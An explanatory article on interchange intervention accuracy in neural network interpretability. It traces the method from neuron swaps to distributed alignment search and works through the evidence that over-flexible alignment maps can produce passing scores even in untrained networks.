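# Interchange intervention accuracy and the problem of over-flexible alignment maps

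## How swapping internal states tests whether a network follows an algorithm

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute. It grades claims that a network solves its task by following a particular algorithm. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the matching part from a run on another input, lets the network finish, and compares its output with what the algorithm would give after the corresponding replacement. IIA is the share of these swaps for which the two outputs agree. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed the score in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022), and it was still the typical measure when *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) appeared.

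Researchers can read and alter every number in a network, but a few million multiplications explain very little to a person. People want a short description in terms they understand, ideally one that predicts what the network will do on untried inputs. An algorithm can be such a description, but networks come without labels, so a person or a search procedure has to decide which part of the network's state matches which step of the algorithm. If the search is flexible enough, the match it finds may reflect the search more than the network.

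### Three algorithms with the same outputs

The standard small example is hierarchical equality. The input is a row of four items, and the task is to say whether the answer to "are the first two the same?" agrees with the answer to "are the last two the same?" (A, A, B, B) gets a yes because both pairs match, and (A, B, C, D) gets a yes because neither does. (A, B, C, C) gets a no because only one pair matches. Psychologists have long used tasks like this to test abstract thought, since the answer depends on a relation between relations and not on any particular object. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it (chimpanzees and two-year-olds only with some symbolic help), while pigeons have not. Some researchers argued that neural networks could not learn the task in a way that generalises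 to new objects. Networks turned out to be able to, which left the question of how they do it.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares three algorithms for this task. The most obvious one decides whether the items in the first pair are equal, does the same for the second pair, and compares the two results. Another makes that decision only for the first pair and does everything else in a single final step. The third carries the first item forward unprocessed and leaves all the work to the final step. All three give the right answer on every input and differ only in what they store midway, so a network that is always right fits all three equally well, however much its outputs are tested.

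One easy way to examine a network partway through its computation is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal values whether, say, the first two items match. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses this information, because information can be present inside a network without affecting its output. They construct a simple network in which a probe finds such unused information. To test whether the network uses the information, we can change the internal state and see what happens to the answer.

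### Causal models and causal abstraction

Comparing a network with an algorithm step by step requires describing both in the same way, here as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables.

The two-verdict algorithm takes four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each of which is 0 or 1 in this example. A variable B₁ equals 1 if x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ equals 1 if x₃ = x₄ and 0 otherwise. The answer C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂ and 0 ("no") otherwise. Running the algorithm means setting the inputs, then computing B₁ and B₂, then C. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0.

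An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. For example, if we keep the input (1, 1, 0, 1) but force B₁ to 0, C becomes 1. This shows that the two pairs would have been alike if the first pair had differed.

A neural network can be described in the same way. It turns its input into a list of numbers, turns that list into another list, and so on until the output. Each list is the hidden state at one layer, and each number in it (a unit, or neuron) is a variable. The rule for computing a unit is typically a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers followed by a simple non-linear function. Anyone with the weights can set any unit to any value and run the remaining layers from there.

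Suppose now that someone offers a translation from states of the network into states of the algorithm. Causal abstraction is the demand that the translation survive intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to agree with translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, which is roughly how *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) words it. As an equation:

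τ(Run(N under i)) = Run(A under ω(i))

N is the network, A is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates states. The equation must hold for every i that has a counterpart.

Before the idea was applied to neural networks, Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, developed a version for any two causal models that describe one system at different levels of detail. They hold that a coarse statement such as "Raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful as a causal claim only if the coarse model is consistent with the detailed one in this way. Their definition puts few restrictions on how one model is translated into the other. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction,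 which they considered the cleanest of several options. It gives each variable of the algorithm, which is the high-level model, its own group of low-level variables. The groups do not overlap, and the value of each high-level variable depends only on its own group. Some low-level variables may go unused.

### A hand-built network

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network small enough to check with a pencil, with weights chosen so that the two-verdict algorithm is a constructive abstraction of it. Its one non-linear ingredient is ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first layer has four units:

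h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)  
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)  
h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, and their sum is the distance between the first two items, a = |x₁ − x₂|. In the same way h₃ + h₄ gives b = |x₃ − x₄|. With inputs of 0 and 1, a is 0 when the first pair match and 1 when they differ. The second layer then holds ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output unit combines those four with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

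output = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of 0 means yes and anything above 0 means no. If a and b are both 0, the output is 0. If both are 1, the sum inside is −1.98 and ReLU turns it into 0. If one is 1 and the other is 0, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means no. The formula uses 0.99 because with 1 in its place the sum could never rise above 0, so the output would always mean yes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula in a larger version of the network, with 1 − ε in place of 0.99.

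The translation assigns the group {h₁, h₂} to B₁, which takes the value 1 when the two units are equal. For these inputs, that happens only when both are 0. B₂ gets {h₃, h₄} by the same rule, and C gets the output unit. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any translation of this kind breaks down into ignoring some variables, grouping others, and treating several values as one, as when (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different" here.

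### The swap

Setting this network's hidden units to arbitrary values can make the test misleading. If we take an input whose second pair differ and force h₁ to 0.001 and h₂ to 0, both pairs now differ under the translation, so the output should be yes. The actual output is 0.999 − 0.99099, or about 0.008, which means no. But no input of 0s and 1s ever sets h₁ to 0.001, and it would be strange to reject the algorithm over a value the network never produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only values that arise in the model.

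An interchange intervention meets that restriction by copying values from one run of the network into another. It uses two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the values of the chosen units, then runs it on the base, replaces those units' values with the recorded ones, and lets the network compute its output. Many researchers know this procedure as activation patching. The researcher also does the same with the corresponding variable in the algorithm. This method does not require knowing how the network represents "the first pair differ", because the researcher can copy the units' values from a run on any input whose first pair differ.

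With (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base input, a is 0, b is 1, and the output is 0.01, which correctly means no. The source input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. Copying those two values into the base run changes a to 1 and leaves b at 1, so the output is ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, which means yes. In the algorithm, B₁ changes from 1 to 0 and B₂ stays at 0, so its answer is also yes and the swap succeeds.

This swap also suggests that h₁ and h₂ hold more than the first item. That item is 1 in both the base and the source, so if the units held nothing else, copying their values from the source into the base would have left the answer at no.

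### From one swap to a score

A single success could be luck, so IIA repeats the test over all pairs of inputs:

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ 1[ N(base; U ← U(source)) = A(base; V ← V(source)) ]

The sum runs over every choice of base and source among the n possible inputs. V is a variable of the algorithm, and U is the group of units assigned to it. The arrow means "takes the value", and N(…) and A(…) are the answers that the network and the algorithm then give. The bracket is 1 when the answers agree and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out. For large networks there are too many pairs to try, so researchers draw a random sample.

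The hand-built network has 16 inputs and so 256 base-source pairs. With B₁ assigned to {h₁, h₂}, all 256 swaps succeed, an IIA of 100%. This is because the swap gives the first layer the values it would have on an input made of the source's first pair and the base's second pair, and the network gets every ordinary input right. Assigning B₂ to {h₃, h₄} also gives 100%. The rival algorithm that computes an intermediate result only for the first pair scores 100% too, as it should, because it is the same algorithm with B₂ folded into the last step. The rival that carries the first item forward scores 50% on {h₁, h₂}.

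Now assign h₁ alone to B₁. It is a tempting mistake, since h₁ does respond to a first pair that differs, provided the 1 comes first. The second pair has no effect on the count, so it is enough to go through the four possible first pairs in the source and the four in the base:

| First pair in the source | h₁ in the source | Verdict in the source | First pairs in the base for which the swap succeeds |
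|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | same | 3 of 4, all except (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | same | 3 of 4, all except (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | different | 4 of 4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | different | 1 of 4, only (0, 1) |

That makes 11 successes out of 16, or about 69%.

This is worse than it sounds, because a "swap" that replaces nothing, so that the network repeats its answer to the base, already scores 50%. Base and source agree about the first pair half the time. The average also hides the fact that every failure involves the pair (0, 1). Without the four inputs that begin with that pair, h₁ alone scores 100% on the remaining twelve. *Bucketing the Good Apples* criticizes IIA in general for not showing where in the input space the failures fall, and proposes looking for regions of inputs on which the abstraction holds without exception.

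One of the successes in the table is also peculiar. When the source begins (1, 0) and the base begins (0, 1), the swap leaves h₁ and h₂ both at 1, a hidden state that no input can produce. The network happens to answer correctly. Researchers call such a state off-distribution, and it is unclear how much a network's behaviour there reveals about its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

### Changing coordinates

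Geiger and colleagues' 2022 paper illustrates IIA with a network that computes logical AND. The inputs p and q are each 0 or 1. One unit holds 0.45p + 0.05q, the other holds 0.05p + 0.5q, and the network outputs yes when their sum is greater than 1. Its output is correct for all four inputs, but some swaps fail when the first unit is matched to p and the second to q. For example, if the first unit takes its value from the input (1, 0), which is 0.45, and the second takes its value from (1, 1), which is 0.55, the sum is exactly 1 and the network outputs no. The algorithm outputs yes because both of its values are 1. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the IIA is 81.25%.

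The network may still follow the algorithm even though some swaps fail, because each unit holds a mixture of p and q, and a little algebra recovers both. An alignment map does this. It is an invertible function φ that re-describes the hidden state in new coordinates, some of which the researcher then assigns to the algorithm's variables. To make a swap, the researcher applies φ to the hidden states of base and source, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and applies the inverse of φ to get back to ordinary neurons. The network then continues its computation from the new state. In the AND network, a map that solves for p and q makes all 32 swaps succeed. In the hierarchical equality network, the new coordinates can be h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. The next layer depends on the first pair only through the sum, so swapping that one coordinate gives 100%, while swapping either neuron alone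 gives at most 69%. Both maps are linear, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons that also do other work, so some such map is usually necessary, and since 2023 researchers have mostly had a computer learn it.

However, invertible functions can do much more than unmix. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the same task. In it, D₁ records whether the first pair match, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. A probe would find the first verdict in D₁ even though nothing depends on D₁, and interventions ought to expose that. But suppose we keep D₁ and replace D₂ with a coordinate that is 1 when D₁ = D₂ and 0 when they differ. This change is invertible, and the new coordinate always equals B₂, because the final answer agrees with the first verdict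 exactly when the second pair match.

In the earlier swap, the base (1, 1, 0, 1) gives D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, so the new coordinates are (1, 0). A source whose first pair differ supplies a 0 for the first coordinate, giving (0, 0). Translated back, D₁ is 0 and D₂ must be unequal to it, so D₂ is 1 and the output is yes, as the two-verdict algorithm requires. Every other swap also succeeds, so the circuit scores 100% for the algorithm, even though the first verdict has no influence on anything in the circuit itself. The swaps succeed because the map changes D₂ whenever the swap changes D₁. No linear map could do this in this circuit, since a linear map that raises D₂ when D₁ rises must lower it when D₁ falls, and the algorithm needs the answer to flip in both cases.

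Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether we should say that this circuit implements the two-verdict algorithm. They define implementation only relative to a class of permitted maps. The class might contain just rotations, which are linear maps that preserve lengths, or all invertible linear maps, or every invertible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if every invertible function is permitted, then under fairly weak assumptions any network counts as implementing any algorithm. The significance of an IIA of 100% therefore depends on which maps are permitted.

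## 2020 to 2023: from swapping neurons to swapping learned directions

### The first swaps

The first interchange interventions tested how a language network handles the word "not". Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They built 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in a single noun. For example, if three children are not holding plants, then they are not holding flowers, because flowers are plants, but the reverse does not follow. Without "not", the inference works only from flowers to plants. A short algorithm labels every pair correctly. It finds the relation between the two nouns, then reverses that relation if the sentences contain "not". The relation between the nouns is its only intermediate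 variable.

Four networks trained on general inference data all did badly on the negated pairs. BERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on large amounts of text, got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right and 2.2% of the pairs with it. After further training on some of the negated pairs, it reached 90% on negated pairs whose nouns had not appeared in that training. Memorising noun pairs can't explain this, so it was at least plausible that BERT had learned the two-step algorithm.

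At each layer, BERT holds a separate list of 768 numbers for every word. The noun verdict could be almost anywhere, so Geiger and colleagues searched only three positions in each of the 12 layers: the two nouns and a special marker at the start of the input that the network uses to produce its answer. Testing every pair of examples at all 36 locations would have taken almost 300 million swaps. They instead sampled some swaps at each location, picked the location that looked best (layer 3, above the second sentence's noun), and ran all of the roughly 7 million swaps there. Each swap replaced all 768 numbers in the list.

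Some swaps failed, so the researchers looked for subsets of examples within which every swap gave the algorithm's answer. The four largest they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. If swaps had changed the output at random, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 members would have been below one hundred-millionth. This rules out chance, but chance is a weak baseline, and the largest subset was less than 4% of the data.

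If every example in a subset has the same noun verdict, the algorithm predicts that no swap will change the output, so a location with no influence on the output would match the prediction perfectly. To rule this out, they required each subset to contain at least one swap that changed the network's answer.

A year later, Geiger and colleagues connected this procedure to the theory of causal abstraction and moved to harder sentence pairs, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. A tree-shaped algorithm generates the correct labels by working out the relation between matching words, then phrases, then whole sentences. BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right. A bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, got 46.3%, despite scoring 99.4% on its training data.

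For each of 13 points in the tree, they wrote an algorithm with that point as its only intermediate variable and tried to match it to dozens of locations in BERT. They drew 1,000 examples and ran a million swaps per location. The best result was for the relation between the object phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread". In BERT, every swap succeeded within a subset of 383 examples, while the equivalent subset in the LSTM had only 7. BERT's other subsets ranged from 55 to 214 examples, and the LSTM's never exceeded 25. Probes detected the object-phrase relation at nearly every location tested in BERT, but swaps worked at only a few, so the swaps were the more demanding test.

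Geiger and colleagues also tried 22 variants of the object-phrase algorithm, in which the intermediate variable depended on one word more, or one or two words fewer. All of them did worse, which they took as further support for the original. But the best variant, which adds the subject noun of the first sentence, reached 37.2%, only 11 examples in 1,000 behind the original. That noun has no bearing on how the objects are related, so such a small lead isn't much reason to prefer the original.

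### Training a network to pass

The 2021 method takes a finished network and looks for an alignment. In 2022, Geiger and colleagues reversed this with interchange intervention training. The researcher decides in advance which neurons should hold which variable, then trains the network's weights until the swaps succeed. In the notation used above for IIA, with θ for the weights, training minimises

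Σ Loss( A(base; V ← V(source)), N_θ(base; U ← U(source)) )

The sum is over pairs of base and source inputs, and the loss measures how far the network's output is from the algorithm's. Each update adjusts the weights that produced the source's values as well as those used in the base run. If the loss falls to zero on every pair, IIA is 100%. In the small AND network with an IIA of 81.25%, a single update made every swap succeed.

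A larger experiment used grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. In the test images, digits appeared in positions where they had never appeared in training. An image network trained in the ordinary way got 99.1% of the training images right and none of the test images. Its IIA for an algorithm that reads the digits and then looks up the right one was 88.8% on training images and 20.6% on test images. With interchange intervention training, test accuracy rose to 93.9% and test IIA to 94.9%.

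High accuracy also did not guarantee high IIA. On the bakers-and-bread task, extra training examples made by exchanging phrases between sentences gave BERT perfect accuracy, but its IIA remained very low. Only the networks trained on swaps did well on both. Measuring IIA at neurons chosen in advance could therefore show that a network gave all the right answers without keeping its variables where the researcher expected them.

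Such a network might still have kept them somewhere else.

### Why whole neurons were the wrong unit

Nothing in ordinary training makes a network store each variable in its own set of neurons. The next layer first takes weighted sums of all its inputs, so it can use a variable spread over forty neurons about as easily as one stored in a single neuron. The 2020 experiments had already suggested that whole lists of 768 numbers might be too coarse a unit, but the remedy proposed there was to look at individual neurons.

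Searching through sets of neurons becomes impractical as layers grow. A layer of 32 neurons contains about 600 million sets of 16. Geiger and colleagues measured roughly one second per set in 2023, and at that rate trying them all would take 19 years. BERT has too many sets for any computer to try. Researchers therefore tried a few hand-picked sets, such as runs of adjacent neurons, and could easily miss the best one.

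A faster computer wouldn't solve the problem, because the right set may not exist. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with another network for logical AND, whose two neurons hold the inputs p and q rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q  
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs yes when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The first neuron, the second, or both might hold p, but each choice fails on at least one swap. For example, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping h₁ sets it to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. The total is 1.54, so the network outputs no, but the algorithm outputs yes because p and q are now both 1. The two variables lie along directions that combine both neurons, and a search over sets of neurons does not test those directions.

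### How distributed alignment search works

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches over directions. It goes as follows:

1. Train the network on its task, then freeze its weights. Write down the algorithm to test.
2. Choose a layer, and choose how many coordinates each of the algorithm's variables will get.
3. Run the network on a base input and on one source input for each variable to be swapped. Record the hidden state at the chosen layer each time.
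4. Multiply every recorded state by the same rotation matrix R to get its new coordinates.
5. In the base's rotated state, overwrite each swapped variable's coordinates with those from its source. Keep all the other coordinates.
6. Rotate the result back into ordinary neurons and let the network finish its computation.
7. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.
8. Adjust R slightly so that the network's output moves towards the algorithm's, and repeat with new inputs.

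Steps 4 to 6 fit into one formula. Write h(x) for the hidden state on input x, b for the base, and s₁ to s_k for the sources. The new hidden state is

h* = R⁻¹( P₀R h(b) + P₁R h(s₁) + … + P_kR h(s_k) )

P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the first variable and sets the rest to zero, and P₂ and later projections do the same for their own variables. P₀ keeps the coordinates that retain their base values. For the AND network, the right R rotates the state back by 20 degrees, which makes the new coordinates exactly p and q. The base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1) therefore have the rotated states (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which the inverse of R maps to h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs yes, and the swap that failed before now succeeds.

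Finding R is the new part. IIA itself is a poor guide for the search, since it only counts successes, and a tiny change to R usually leaves the count where it was. DAS instead minimises

L(R) = Σ CE( A(b; V₁ ← V₁(s₁), …, V_k ← V_k(s_k)), N(b; h ← h*) )

The sum is over choices of base and sources. CE is cross-entropy, which is smaller when the network gives the algorithm's answer a higher probability. Unlike a count, it changes smoothly with R, so gradient descent can improve R in small steps. Interchange intervention training used the same loss to train the network's weights with the alignment fixed, whereas here the weights are fixed and the loss is used to learn the alignment.

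DAS still requires a person to choose the layer and the number of coordinates per variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that also learns how many coordinates to use, and applied it to the language model Alpaca. *RAVEL* (2024) reports that another variant, applied to Llama2-7B, got the best results on the paper's own benchmark.

Restricting R to rotations was also a choice. Geiger and colleagues point out that the formula makes sense for any invertible function R, and that a non-linear map might suit a variable stored along a curved surface in the space of hidden states. But non-linear maps were hard to compute, and Geiger and colleagues thought the linear connections inside networks made them unlikely to be necessary. They left such maps to future work.

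### Results on hierarchical equality

The main test of DAS used the hierarchical equality task. Geiger and colleagues represented each object as a random list of numbers and trained a small network with three hidden layers on the task. The network got every answer right, including on objects that were not in its training data. They then ran DAS separately at each layer for each of the three candidate algorithms. The ranges below cover six settings, which vary in layer size (16 or 32 neurons) and number of coordinates. Guessing would score about 50%.

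| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on both pairs | DAS | 88–100% | 51–67% | 49–53% |
| | Search over runs of neurons | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| | Neuron alignment nearest to the rotation | 73% | 56% | 48% |
| Verdict on the first pair only | DAS | 85–99% | 54–65% | 50% |
| | Search over runs of neurons | 64% | 64% | 57% |
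| | Neuron alignment nearest to the rotation | 60% | 50% | 49% |
| Identity of the first item | DAS | 49–52% | 52–55% | 50–52% |
| | Search over runs of neurons | 50% | 51% | 54% |
| | Neuron alignment nearest to the rotation | 46% | 47% | 48% |

The two-verdict algorithm reached 100% at layer 1, compared with 73% for the best alignment with actual neurons. At the same layer, the algorithm that carries the first item forward stayed at chance. As one would hope from a good test, it separated algorithms with identical outputs and favoured the one that cognitive scientists had widely assumed. A natural explanation for the fall after layer 1 is that the network has begun to merge the two verdicts into an answer by layer 2. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with more flexible maps, the scores were much higher.

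The neuron baselines deserve some caution, because a low score can mean that the search failed. The 73% comes from replacing the learned rotation with the closest map that only reorders neurons and flips signs. The direct search covered only runs of adjacent neurons and reached 60%, so it clearly missed better sets. DAS can fail this way too. For the first-pair verdict at layer 3, it scored 50%, while the search over neurons reached 57%. DAS can choose maps that only reorder neurons, so gradient descent seems to have failed to find a slightly better one.

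Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the coordinates for "the first pair match" stored whether the items matched, or just the two items, from which the network could work that out later. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one inside those coordinates to find the identity of the first item. The second rotation scored 50–51%, no better than guessing, so they concluded that the network had stored the relation itself.

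The same check gave a different result for BERT, which was fine-tuned until it solved the noun pairs from 2020 perfectly. At layer 9, with 256 coordinates each for the noun verdict and the presence of "not", every swap succeeded. The best neuron alignment scored 51%. The perfect score was a large advance on the earlier subset of 98 examples, although the two measures aren't directly comparable, because one failed swap disqualifies a pair from a subset but barely changes an average.

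But when they trained a second rotation inside the coordinates for the noun verdict, they could isolate the identity of a single noun with an IIA of 97–98%. They concluded that what had looked like a verdict was a "data structure" holding the two nouns. Copying both nouns from source to base also carries over the relation between them, so the swaps produce the results the algorithm predicts even if the network has not yet computed the relation at that point. An IIA of 100% was compatible with both accounts of what the coordinates contained, and the second rotation was needed to distinguish them.

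### What a high score was thought to show

In 2022, Geiger and colleagues wrote that at an IIA of 100% the algorithm explains how the network behaves, and that higher scores better justify reasoning about the algorithm in place of the network. The 2023 paper similarly concluded from its equality results that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm".

When an alignment is learned, such a conclusion has to rest on swaps not used in training. The scores in the table above are the best IIA from three attempts, measured on the same swaps that DAS used to fit the rotation. Geiger and colleagues also set aside 19,200 swaps for each algorithm and tracked IIA on those during training. The reasoning was the same as for any fitted model. A rotation of a 16-number state has only 120 adjustable angles, and DAS fitted it to 640,000 swaps, so it had little capacity to memorise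 individual cases. If the rotation also worked on new swaps, it had presumably captured a regularity, and that regularity was presumably in the network.

The second "presumably" is the problem. DAS picks R to make swaps succeed, so the score is the best the search could achieve and shows only that some permitted map passes. Testing on unseen swaps guards against a map that has memorised its training pairs, but not against one that computes part of the algorithm itself. The invertible map for the circuit with D₁ and D₂ did this, and it would pass on every pair of inputs. A rotation is too simple to do the same in that circuit.

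Researchers already knew this problem from probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself and reveal little about the network. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues guarded against it with small linear probes and checked how well those probes learned random labels. The corresponding check for DAS used networks with random weights, which had learned nothing and got hierarchical equality right half the time. Geiger and colleagues froze these networks and trained rotations to make the swaps succeed.

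In small networks that had not learned the task, DAS could not raise IIA at all. IIA went up when the researchers made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They had predicted this, because a larger layer contains more random structure for DAS to search through. They took the experiment as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The results from the small networks support that conclusion, but those from the large ones are harder to reconcile with it, because DAS still found directions in them that changed the output as the algorithm required, even though they had not learned the task either.

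## 2023 to 2025: the test on language models, and early signs that the search can create a pass

DAS first reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on networks that were small or that researchers had trained further on the task under study. Large language models have much longer hidden states, and nobody builds them for a single task. In 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* applied DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. At each of its 32 layers, Alpaca holds 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Ordinary DAS would need a separate search for every possible number of coordinates per variable, which is infeasible at that size.

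### Learning how many coordinates to swap

Gradient descent can't adjust a whole number in small steps. Boundless DAS therefore replaces the number of coordinates with two movable boundaries, c₁ and c₂, and swaps whatever lies between them. During training the boundaries are blurred. For the rotated coordinate in position i, the share of its value that comes from the source input is

m(i) = σ((i − c₁)/β) × σ((c₂ − i)/β)

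Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the amount of blur. Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 300. With β at 50, coordinate 150 takes 91% of its value from the source, and coordinate 350, which is outside the boundaries, still takes 27%. With β at 0.1, those shares are 100% and 0%. Training lowers β from the first value to the second, and afterwards every share becomes exactly 0 or 1. The rest works as in DAS, with the new hidden state

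h* = R⁻¹( (1 − m) ∘ R h(b) + m ∘ R h(s) )

where ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The rotation R and the boundaries are trained together on the same loss as before. In successful runs each variable ended up with 5–10% of the coordinates. In other runs the boundaries closed up completely, which meant the search had found nothing useful to swap at that location.

### Is the price between the bounds?

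The researchers needed a task with an intermediate step that an open model of 2023 could do, and they struggled to find one. In the task they chose, the prompt gives a lower bound, an upper bound and an amount in dollars, and the model has to say yes only if the amount lies between the bounds. Alpaca got 85% right. They tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| What the algorithm computes midway | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
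|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 70% | about 60% |
| The two bounds as a single interval | 72% | about 60% |

In one example swap, the base input has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and an amount of 1.50, and the source has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and an amount of 9.50. The correct answer is no for both, because the base amount is too low and the source amount is too high. If the swap replaces the base's value for "above the lower bound" with the source's, the first algorithm outputs yes, because 1.50 is below the base's upper bound of 7.50. A network that only copied the answer from one run to the other would still output no and fail this swap.

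The two algorithms that check bounds did best. It makes sense that both did well, because the first is the second with one of its checks merged into the final step. Each figure is the best over seven layers, many token positions and three training runs, which inflates the scores of all four algorithms. The 90% is higher than Alpaca's accuracy on the task, which can happen when a swap moves the network into a better state than the one it reached on its own. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, IIA for the two-check algorithm still reached 71%. The researchers suggested that Alpaca might be using the same mechanism on those prompts and narrowly missing the right answer.

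They then froze the learned alignments and changed the prompts. An alignment trained only on bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 scored 94% on those bounds and 95% on bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. IIA for the two-check algorithm was 83% both when they put irrelevant sentences before the instruction (for example, "Rhinos are experts at playing hide and seek") and when the instruction asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". In the second case, the alignment did worse in the last few layers at the final token, where the network is presumably preparing the word it will output. This transfer is better evidence than the 86% alone, because a map that had only learned to push the network towards "Yes" should not also work for "True".

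### An untrained network that could be made to answer

Reviewers of the 2023 work asked whether IIA was well calibrated, so the researchers added two controls. The first replaced the learned rotation with a random one. IIA for the two-check algorithm then fell from 83% to 53% at layer 10, at one of the best token positions. The learned directions mattered, but we can't tell from this whether the search discovered them or made them useful.

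The second check addressed that more directly. The researchers took LLaMA-7B, the model from which Alpaca was made, and gave it random weights. The randomized model got almost 0% of the prompts right because it hardly ever output "Yes" or "No". Boundless DAS still reached an IIA of up to 69% at the first layer, depending on the token. Always giving the most frequent answer would score 66%, so the search had probably not built the algorithm inside the random network. But it had found directions that made the network output "Yes" or "No", and it could also find directions that made it output "dog" and "give".

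IIA dropped to 0% both on the changed prompts and when the researchers applied the alignment to a LLaMA-7B with different random weights. They concluded that the structure had arisen by chance, that such accidents might be more likely in very large models, and that their robustness checks had detected this one.

The risk had grown since the hierarchical equality experiments, where DAS had thousands of training swaps for each adjustable angle. A rotation of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million angles, and Boundless DAS fitted it to 20,000 examples. Many of those angles make no difference to a given swap, but around a million do. The argument that a rotation is too simple to memorise its training data was good for small networks but no longer held.

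### "Dog" and "give" as a control

A year later, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, turned the trick with "dog" and "give" into a systematic control. They used 29 tasks about English grammar and the Pythia models, a family of language models trained on identical data. In one task, a sentence beginning "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and one beginning "The authors near the senators" should continue with "are". The swap copies a single direction a of the hidden state from the second sentence to the first:

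h* = h(b) + ((h(s) − h(b)) · a) a

If a carries the number of the subject, the network should now assign the higher probability to "are". Arora and colleagues measured how far the swap shifted the odds between the two words, whereas IIA counts successes. Their scale is logarithmic, and 0 means no effect.

Several methods can supply the direction. DAS trains it to make the swap work, using the network's outputs. A linear probe trained to separate singular from plural subjects also provides a direction, but its training doesn't use those outputs.

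For the control, which they adapted from earlier work on probes, Arora and colleagues kept the sentences and changed the words that the swap should produce. In a task about gender, for example, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". No language model uses the gender of a subject to choose between "dog" and "give", so success on the control comes from the method. They called the real score minus the control score selectivity.

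| Parameters in the model | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 70 million | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 1.4 billion | 9.58 | 3.48 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS had by far the largest effect at every size. But most of that effect disappeared after the subtraction, and the probe was more selective than DAS in models with 160 million parameters or more. A probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because its control score is sometimes negative. Arora and colleagues thought much of DAS's advantage came from its access to the outputs during training. They also tested a model with 1 billion parameters at different points in its training, and DAS found an effect at every point, including before training began.

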